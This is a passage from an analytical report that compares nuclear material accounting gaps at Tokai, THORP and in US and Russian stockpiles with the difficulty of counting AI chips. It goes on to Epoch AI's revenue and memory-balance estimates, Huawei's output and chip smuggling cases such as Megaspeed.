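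When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium stuck in the glove boxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kg, and France's Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. If it did, someone could have removed 31 kg before the clean-up, and the amount recovered would still have matched the operator's estimate.

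### The Tokai reprocessing plant

A second plant at Tokai dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes since 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that this was 206 kg less than expected. The gap was nearly 3% of the plutonium that had supposedly entered the plant, or about 26 significant quantities.

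The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference, the amount a sender reports minus the amount the recipient measures. Reactor operators cannot weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel, so they calculated it with computer models of how fuel changes in a reactor. The reprocessing plant dissolved the fuel and measured the plutonium in a tank. An error in either figure would look like missing plutonium, just as an error in estimated chip sales would look like missing chips.

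In April 2003 the Japanese government revised the gap down to 59 kg. The science ministry (MEXT) explained the revision in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to accounting at the Tokai reprocessing plant.

| Where the 206 kg went | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Residue rinsed off filters into liquid waste, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 |
| Radioactive decay before the fuel reached the tank, which the accounts ignored until 1994 | 29 |
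| Plutonium stuck to the fuel's discarded metal casing | 12 |
| Remaining difference | 59 |

The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given measurement and calculation errors, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. That amount is still more than seven significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues question how the government arrived at such precise figures when plutonium in waste and metal casings is so hard to measure. That is a fair objection to the individual numbers, but the main explanation was not new in 2003. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* notes that Japan and the IAEA had agreed in 1996 to sample the liquid waste at random. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

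### The leak at THORP

On 20 April 2005, staff at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, found a broken pipe just above one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming fuel. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked onto the floor of a heavily shielded cell. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* puts the loss at 22 tonnes of fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, while Kuperman and colleagues give 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Either estimate amounts to at least 20 significant quantities. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, the leak began at least eight months before it was discovered.

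The accounts had given an early sign of the leak. A batch of fuel processed in July and August 2004 showed a shipper-receiver difference slightly outside the normal range, but according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the safeguards staff were not concerned. Modern Power Systems gives the difference as 0.59%, against a tolerance of ±0.45%. The leak sped up suddenly in January 2005, and in March the difference reached 3%, more than six times the tolerance. Staff suspected a mistake in the complicated calculation, and were not convinced that the uranium was missing until they did a further calculation in April.

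Ignoring the first reading is easier to excuse than ignoring the second, because plants sometimes exceed their tolerance by chance, even when no material has been diverted. The second reading, a difference of 3%, is much harder to attribute to chance, yet it took another month to find the leak. The operators had also failed to respond properly to uranium in samples from the drainage sumps.

Kuperman and colleagues credit the plant's accountants with noticing the problem before its safety detectors, several of which were faulty. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, had access to the same records but did not raise an alarm. In 2001 the operator and Euratom had jointly described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was not designed to follow material in anything close to real time. Lovett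 had hoped that frequent balances would let inspectors catch small losses at large plants, but at THORP a loss of more than 20 significant quantities went unnoticed for months.

None of the plutonium had left the building. But a secret pipe to a weapons laboratory could have produced the same 3% discrepancy in March, and only a physical search of the plant could show whether any plutonium had been removed.

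### The American balances

The United States has published balances for its entire weapons programme. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports that the government produced or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium and removed 14.0 tonnes, mostly as waste or in weapons and tests. After a 0.1-tonne adjustment for classified transactions and rounding, 97.8 tonnes should have remained. The recorded inventory was 95.4 tonnes, which leaves an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes, or 2.1% of the total produced or acquired. This difference equals 300 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

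The department attributes much of the gap to waste. Between 1954 and 1970, the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado sent contaminated waste to Idaho for burial. According to the plant's records, the waste contained 332.5 kg of plutonium. A later study of the records raised this to 1,101.2 kg, more than three times as much. The instruments of the 1950s and 1960s could not measure the contents of the waste containers well. Correcting the books for this waste alone would reduce the national inventory difference by about 0.8 tonnes.

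The gap had already fallen from 2.8 tonnes in 1994, because workers closing Rocky Flats and cleaning up Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington state, recovered about 0.4 tonnes previously counted as missing. The department also estimates that American waste contains 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, although the balance includes only 7.8 tonnes of discards. The two totals do not cover exactly the same material, but the 1.9-tonne difference suggests that unrecorded waste could explain most of the remaining gap.

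An independent estimate complicates this explanation. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate that American weapons sites had discarded 12.7 tonnes of plutonium by 2009. Replacing the 7.8 tonnes in the official balance with this figure would turn the 2.4-tonne shortfall into a 2.5-tonne surplus. Either the waste estimate is too high or the government made more plutonium than its early records show. The department acknowledges uncertainty about both production and waste, especially before 1970.

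For highly enriched uranium, the inventory difference is larger in tonnes but much smaller as a percentage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* reports 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 acquired between 1945 and September 1996, and an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes. The difference is 0.4% of the amount acquired, or 128 significant quantities. The calculated and actual inventories match at 620.3 tonnes only because the calculation subtracts the 3.2 tonnes as though it were an ordinary removal.

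Missing records can also make a stock look too large. When the department tried to balance total uranium instead of uranium-235 alone, it found 9.6 tonnes more than its records accounted for. The likely cause is that the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had blended highly enriched uranium with less enriched material, which increased the quantity, and the department had no figures for this blending before 1976. It also had to rely on some records originally compiled for other purposes.

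Many small errors ran in the same direction, so they accumulated over the decades. *Highly Enriched Uranium* explains that if a plant fails to measure tiny amounts of uranium in its waste, the books will always list slightly more than the plant holds. Uranium stuck in ducts and equipment has the same effect. In a chip account, operators who scrapped chips without reporting it would likewise create a shortfall that grew every year.

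These percentages would look acceptable in most kinds of bookkeeping, but in a country with ten million AI accelerators, a 0.4% gap is 40,000 chips and a 2.1% gap is 210,000, enough to fill ten data centres of 20,000 chips each.

### Russia's stock

Russia has published no comparable balance, and it may not be able to produce a good one. Soviet plants relied on guards and fences to protect their nuclear material and did not routinely compare their records with measured stocks. Outside analysts have to reconstruct production from what they know of reactor power and enrichment capacity, then subtract known uses.

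The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms control experts, has estimated that Russia has about 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, give or take 120 tonnes, and 128 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, give or take 8. The panel's uranium figures assume 90% enrichment, so the 120-tonne margin of error is equivalent to about 108 tonnes of uranium-235.

| Stock | Gap or error | Share | Significant quantities |
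|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium, 1944–2009 | 2.4 tonnes | 2.1% of acquisitions | 300 |
| US highly enriched uranium, 1945–1996 | 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 | 0.4% of acquisitions | 128 |
| Russian weapons-grade plutonium | ±8 tonnes | 6% of stock | 1,000 |
| Russian highly enriched uranium | ±120 tonnes | 18% of stock | About 4,300 |

The American figures are differences between the government's records and its measurements, whereas the Russian figures reflect the uncertainty in outsiders' estimates and do not imply that any uranium is missing. But if Russia declared 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium while actually holding 800, both amounts would fall well within the panel's range, so the estimate could not reveal the discrepancy. Public estimates of a country's AI chips have the same limitation.

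### Opening declarations in South Africa and North Korea

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. IAEA inspectors therefore had to establish whether the declaration included all the highly enriched uranium that South Africa had made.

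The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant that had started up in the 1970s and closed in 1990. Inspectors used its operating records to work out how much it could have produced. Their first uranium-235 balance did not close. After further work on the records and on the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. This took about two years, even though the programme was small, had one main source of material, and belonged to a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed. An omission smaller than the error in the reconstruction would still have escaped notice.

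A government joining a chip agreement might cooperate just as fully and still lack the records, because companies that bought chips before the agreement would have had no duty to log each one. Reconstructing past chip stocks could therefore be harder than tracking new deliveries.

In its opening declaration, submitted in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors tested this account by taking samples from the plant and its waste and measuring the plutonium's decay. Plutonium-241 slowly turns into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium already present, so inspectors can date the separation from the amount that has built up since. The samples indicated several separations in different years, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly produced in separating it.

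The measurements contradicted the declaration but did not establish whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. The IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chip's serial number can help show when it was made, but a chip has no equivalent of americium to reveal how many others its owner had obtained.

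When the Tokai glove boxes became news in 1994, North Korea accused the IAEA of a double standard. In a statement that appears in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/452*, it said the agency was making an issue of a tiny amount of North Korean plutonium while defending a formidable amount in Japan. The complaint had some force on quantity alone, since 90 grams is about 1% of a significant quantity and Japan's gap was more than eight significant quantities. But North Korea had admitted to only those 90 grams, and the dispute was about what it had left out. Japan could identify the boxes that held its plutonium and eventually opened them, while North Korea had kept inspectors away from the places that might have settled the matter.

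The inspectors had one more source of evidence, the fuel still inside North Korea's reactor. Measuring selected fuel rods could have helped them work out how long the fuel had been there, and so whether the operators had secretly removed an earlier load. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting the inspectors set rods aside. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that almost half the fuel was already out, and that the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, had warned that the chance to select and secure rods would disappear within days. North Korea finished unloading the reactor, and the IAEA never established how much plutonium the country had made before 1992.

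## How many chips were made: production and sales records

AI chip output should be easier to reconstruct than North Korea's plutonium production, because manufacturers test and record every part. But the records are split among several companies that seldom publish them, so outsiders have to estimate output from revenue, analysts' reports and the supply of scarce components.

### From wafer to accelerator

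An accelerator starts on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints dozens of identical circuits on the wafer, tests them and cuts the wafer into separate logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and several HBM stacks on a base layer that wires them together. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS. After a final test, the chip is ready for sale.

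| Stage | Record | Error when inferring the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Wafers completed, dies that passed the test | Unknown share of working dies |
| HBM | Stacks shipped and their capacity | Memory held in stock, different amounts per chip |
| Packaging | Packages started and completed | Failed packages, which also destroy good dies and memory |
| Final test and storage | Serial numbers, finished stock | Downgraded and unsold chips |
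| Sale | Invoices | Discounts, chips sold inside complete servers |

The share of dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI puts it at 50–85% for the most advanced processes and at 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS packaging. If a foundry completes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, between 300,000 and 510,000 of the dies will work. The foundry knows the exact number, but an outsider with only the wafer count has to estimate it.

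Yield also depends on the size of the die, because a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% for a phone chip of 137 mm² would yield only 12% for an AI die of 800 mm².

A dishonest manufacturer could hide good dies among the rejects. If 65% of the 600,000 dies work and the foundry reports 60%, it has 30,000 unreported good dies. A verifier would have to check the rejects, as with chips reported as burnt out. Manufacturers can also disable the faulty part of a die and sell the die as a slower model, so even an accurate count of dies does not determine their computing capacity.

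The delay between making a chip and selling it adds another source of error. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold, although its FAQ gives 12 weeks. Spending on components by the four largest American designers rose 5.4-fold between early 2024 and late 2025, or about 2% a week. At that rate, a two-week mistake in the delay changes the expected output by about 4%.

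Accounts based on sales omit finished chips until someone buys them, which can take months. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an upgraded version of the H100, in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, the United States had blocked exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Epoch AI divided this sum by its estimate of the production cost per chip to estimate that the stock contained 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports.

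### Counting chips from revenue

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from the company's revenue. It first subtracts 1–5% of quarterly computing revenue for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's managers say when they present the quarterly results, and divides each model's share by a range of average prices from press and analyst reports. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and uses the middle 90% of the estimates as its 90% interval.

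In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the average price was between $33,000 and $42,000. That revenue corresponds to about 333,000 chips at the lower price and 262,000 at the higher price. The geometric mean of the two prices, $37,200, gives about 295,000 chips.

The price range is partly a matter of judgement. Nvidia sells many Blackwells in complete racks, so part of the rack price covers other equipment. Rack prices implied $35,000–40,000 per chip, and Epoch AI widened this range by an amount that it admits has no firm basis.

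Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales to reassign the chips to calendar quarters. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 201,000 Blackwells for the last three months of 2024, with a 90% interval from 172,000 to 235,000. The interval's width is 31% of the estimate. The price range alone would produce a width of 24%, and the rest presumably comes from uncertainty about how revenue divides among chip models.

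For the third quarter of 2025, the same table gives 541,000 B300 chips, with an interval from 461,000 to 638,000. Even if inspectors counted every surviving B300 from that quarter perfectly, the smallest detectable diversion would be the full width of the interval, about 177,000 chips.

### The check against Nvidia's figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company shipped outside China through October 2025. He gave 6 million for Blackwell, but he counted the two dies in each chip separately, so the total is 3 million chips.

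| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.30 million | 4 million | +7.5% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The model's total chip count is close to Nvidia's only because it overestimates Hoppers and underestimates Blackwells. These errors cancel less well in computing capacity, because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. The model estimates 10.7 million H100e, about 7% below the 11.6 million from Nvidia's figures.

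Keeping a separate account for each chip model would create false shortages and hide real losses. If a verifier used Epoch AI's estimates as the book inventory and then counted every chip, about 300,000 Hoppers would seem to be missing although nobody had taken any. Someone could also remove 460,000 Blackwells, equivalent to more than a million H100e, and the remaining Blackwells would match the books.

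The gap between the Blackwell estimate and Nvidia's figure is also too large for the published intervals. If the errors in different quarters were independent, they would largely cancel, and the 90% interval for all Blackwells would be about 160,000 chips either side of the estimate. If the errors all ran in the same direction, the upper end of the interval would be 2.97 million, just short of Nvidia's figure. The quarterly errors must therefore be largely shared, and they are probably larger than the intervals imply. Nvidia's figure is rounded, but Epoch AI doubts that rounding explains the gap, because the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down.

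Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, but this would explain only about half of the Blackwell gap. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion of revenue, which would pay for about 225,000 Blackwells. To explain the rest, the average price of a Blackwell would have to be about 8% lower than the price used in the model. That is plausible, because Epoch AI used the prices of chips sold in racks, and Blackwells sold separately cost less.

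The Hopper figure is a weaker test of the method than it appears. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its prices too high. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its earlier value. Using Nvidia's disclosure this way was reasonable, but it means the estimate of 4.3 million is no longer independent of that disclosure.

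### Chips made for a single company

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so these chips have no market price. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's total payments to Broadcom, then derives a price per chip from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts between 50% and 65%. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one. The same total payment would buy 43% more chips at the lower margin.

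Errors in the mix of chip models can matter more than errors in the count. Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, partly because Google seemed to switch to new models faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, while their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%.

Epoch AI first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and was relatively confident that the number exceeded 2 million. It based this on satellite images and other evidence about two large data centres, and on estimates of the share of all Trainium2 chips that they held. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure, cutting its estimate by 44%.

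The intervals do not account for bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to its total of chips by owner.

### Balancing wafers, packaging and memory

A verifier can also compare the components that factories supplied with the components that known chips required. Any remainder could have gone into undeclared chips. For memory, the requirement is

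HBM value = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by packaging yield accounts for memory lost in failed packages. At $15 a gigabyte and a packaging yield of 97%, one million B300s with 288 gigabytes each need about $4.5 billion of HBM.

Epoch AI has calculated this balance for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity, and memory from memory makers' revenue and market shares. To estimate demand, it adds unsold stock to its own estimates of chip sales and counts each chip in the earlier quarter when its components were used.

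| Component, 2025 | Used by the four designers | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 13% |
| HBM | 90% | 10% |

Logic wafer counts are almost useless for estimating AI chip production, because most logic wafers become phone processors and other products. A 1% error in the 2025 world supply of about 3.8 million wafers is 38,000 wafers, enough for 1.5 million dies at 40 working dies per wafer. Packaging and memory are much more informative, since AI chips use nearly all of both. The unexplained 13% of packaging is about 84,000 wafers, enough for about a million chips at Nvidia's average of roughly 12 chips per packaging wafer.

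The remainder for memory is about $3.5 billion. It includes stock, error, and purchases by designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Huawei. In 10,000 simulations, the four designers' demand exceeded the total supply of HBM about 5% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the remainder is therefore 1.645 sigma, and sigma is about $2.1 billion. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest undeclared production that the balance could reveal would use $7 billion of memory in a year, enough for about 1.6 million B300s. For comparison, Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips of all kinds in 2025.

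Even this limit assumes that the verifier knows how much memory everyone else bought. The balance also uses the same chip estimates as the revenue method, so it is only partly independent. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from the revenue model would have needed about $1.6 billion of HBM. That is less than half of the remainder, so the balance could not have exposed the error that Nvidia's disclosure revealed.

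It did pick up a larger event in the last quarter of 2024, when the four designers' share left $2.65 billion of HBM unexplained, more than a third of world supply. The United States was about to restrict HBM exports to China, and Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December, enough for nearly 900,000 of Huawei's best chips at the time. By the next quarter, the unexplained remainder had fallen to $940 million. But Epoch AI already knew about the stockpiling, and a verifier who saw only the remainder might have attributed it to the timing of deliveries. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

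Other analysts' estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 is close to one outside estimate of 80,000 but well below JP Morgan's 96,000, which may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers. The agreement is encouraging but may partly reflect shared sources, since TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and analysts read the same industry reports.

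### Huawei and other Chinese makers

Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese accelerators. In 2025 Huawei mainly sold the 910B and the 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. Epoch AI has no revenue model for these chips and relies on other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports SemiAnalysis' projection of 805,000 chips for 2025, while TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast from the securities firm Mizuho. The table adds estimates from the research firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department, and converts chip counts to H100e using Epoch AI's averages of about 0.34 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

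| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Mizuho | – | – | 700,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | – |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. The other estimates also differ considerably. SemiAnalysis' total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips but about 40% higher in computing capacity. Bernstein's figure falls outside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, though Epoch AI warns against taking its Huawei intervals too literally.

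Some reports count dies instead of finished chips. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei planned to distribute up to 1 million dies in 2025 and about 1.6 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 would require 1.4 million dies and Bernstein's would require 1.05 million, so the reported figure is closer to Bernstein's.

Chinese foundry records would leave out many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips, because TSMC made them in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got around export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for 1.45 million 910C chips if all of the dies worked.

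Yields at SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, are also poorly known. Mizuho put the yield of the 910C at about 30%. The baseline scenario in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* requires at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910's size, so at that maximum, the difference between a 30% and a 50% yield would be about 320,000 dies a month. Over a year, that is nearly 2 million two-die chips, more than analysts think Huawei makes in total. Huawei reduced the area of each die from about 665 to 400 mm² for its new 950 series. At the defect rate from the phone-chip example, this would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

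Production at SMIC takes about eight months from a fresh wafer to a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At 1.5 million chips a year, about a million chips would be unfinished at any time, and a count of finished products would leave them out.

Memory supply limits Huawei's output more than wafer supply does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. It made this estimate by adding up Huawei's possible sources of memory.

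| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many chips Huawei expects to ship. But half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from another press report of Huawei's plans, so the two figures are not fully independent.

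The other rows depend on uncertain assumptions. Epoch AI calculates that the 2024 stockpile still held enough memory for 280,000 910Cs at the start of 2026, assuming Huawei had received 80% of the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies had accumulated. That number falls to 150,000 if the share was 70% and rises to 410,000 if it was 90%. The estimate is sensitive to this share because it is a small difference between two large quantities, the memory Huawei acquired and the memory it had already used. Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative.

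The supply of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a supplier it did not name. If Chinese output was that small, Huawei either made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimated or got memory from a source the balance omits.

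Revenue is another reason for caution about the chip count. Huawei's expected $12 billion in revenue divided by 1.5 million chips is $8,000 a chip, whereas Epoch AI's table lists the 910B at $15,000 and the 910C at $20,000. The new chips may be cheaper, or the count may be too high. Huawei also keeps some chips for its own cloud business, about 100,000 in 2025 according to Gulf News, and these might bring in no sales revenue.

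Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes how many chips it makes and sells. It made 127,673 in 2025 and sold 117,436. Its reported growth rates imply that it made about 25,000 in 2024 but sold about 39,000. Epoch AI treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI accelerator, and the other 14,000 as small chips for devices outside data centres. It does so because other analysts also put sales of the 590 at about 25,000. But the production figure covers all products, so at least some of the 14,000 probably came from older stock. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates sales of 110,000 Siyuan 590s, worth about 29,000 H100e. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and find enough HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

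## Where chips went: shipment records and smuggling

Even a perfect count of the chips made in a year would not show which country has them. A chip can change hands several times between the factory and the data centre, and each seller usually records only the next buyer.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware notes. A typical chip goes first to a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Gigabyte, which builds it and several others into a server. A distributor may buy the finished server and resell it to a cloud company. The cloud company installs it in a data centre, often in rented space, and sells computing time to remote users, who may be in another country.

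| Holder | What its records usually contain | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips sold to each direct customer | The server maker |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, buyer, delivery address | The first delivery |
| Distributor | Invoices and shipping papers | The next buyer |
| Cloud company | Servers owned and their sites | A later resale or move |
| User | Computing time rented | No record of the chip itself |

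A shipment record that was accurate when written can be wrong a month later. A server containing banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, although its maker had a record of shipping it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

The record can also have the wrong country from the start. Hao Global, a company in Houston, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified its identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in smuggling. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. An American chip account would show those 1,776 as additions with no matching export, so the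 book inventory would stay too high until somebody counted the actual chips.

Transit goods cause a different error. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes servers that companies under investigation bought and sent through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. An analyst who assigned chips to countries by the buyer's address could easily count those servers in Singapore.

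### Chips on the way and chips in store

At any time, some chips have been sold but are not yet running in a data centre. Their number is the rate of sales multiplied by the average delay. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025, or 87,000 a week. If a chip took six weeks on average to get from Nvidia's sale to a working server, about 520,000 chips would be sold but not yet running. A two-week error in the assumed delay would change that estimate by about 173,000 chips worldwide, or 17,000 for a country that buys a tenth of them.

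The dollar value of unsold stock is harder to convert into a number of chips. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, but that figure is based roughly on what the inventory cost, not its selling price, and it includes components and unfinished products. If a third of that value were finished accelerators that had cost $7,000 each, Nvidia would have had a million in stock. Adding them to national accounts would also require knowing which countries' warehouses they were in.

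A verifier who sees a suspicious gap can learn a lot by waiting and counting again, because timing errors correct themselves. A server that was at sea during December's count appears in January's, but a diverted one does not. In a growing market, however, the stock in transit also grows, so part of the gap will persist even if nothing was diverted.

### Megaspeed as an inventory difference

The closest thing to a published chip balance for a single company concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose Nvidia hardware is mostly in Malaysia. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The import figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia had catalogued servers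 and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors. With no opening stock and no recorded exports, failures or scrap, the balance is

inventory difference = 0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

The gap of 50,000 chips is 37% of everything Megaspeed imported. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the missing chips were Blackwell B200s, which would make the total equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. An honest company could show a gap of 50,000 without exceeding the alarm threshold at a 5% false alarm rate only if sigma were at least 30,400 chips, or 22% of imports. Random mistakes in customs forms are very unlikely to produce an error that large.

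Timing could explain more of the gap. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, in November 2025 alone. If the total of 136,000 includes those chips and they arrived after Nvidia's staff did their count, they account for about a third of the gap. One possible explanation for the remaining 32,000 or so is that they were in storage. In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked further warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there.

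Other parts of Nvidia's account conflict with the trade records. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300 imports. In mid-November 2025 it said its inventory checks had found everything in place. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. It also told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through partners, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low.

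If the 50,000 unreported sales are the same 50,000 chips that are missing, this last error would hide the loss from the balance. Nvidia would have compared a list of 86,000 chips with 86,000 chips on the floor and found no difference. As with chips omitted from an opening declaration, only an independent record of additions, here customs data, would reveal the gap.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In a statement dated 23 December 2025, it said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers (quoted in China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia says investigators examined the claims thoroughly and debunked them. On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would make a full inventory of its processors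 (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). The inventory could settle the matter only if it includes serial numbers, not just a total, and these are matched against the suppliers' lists.

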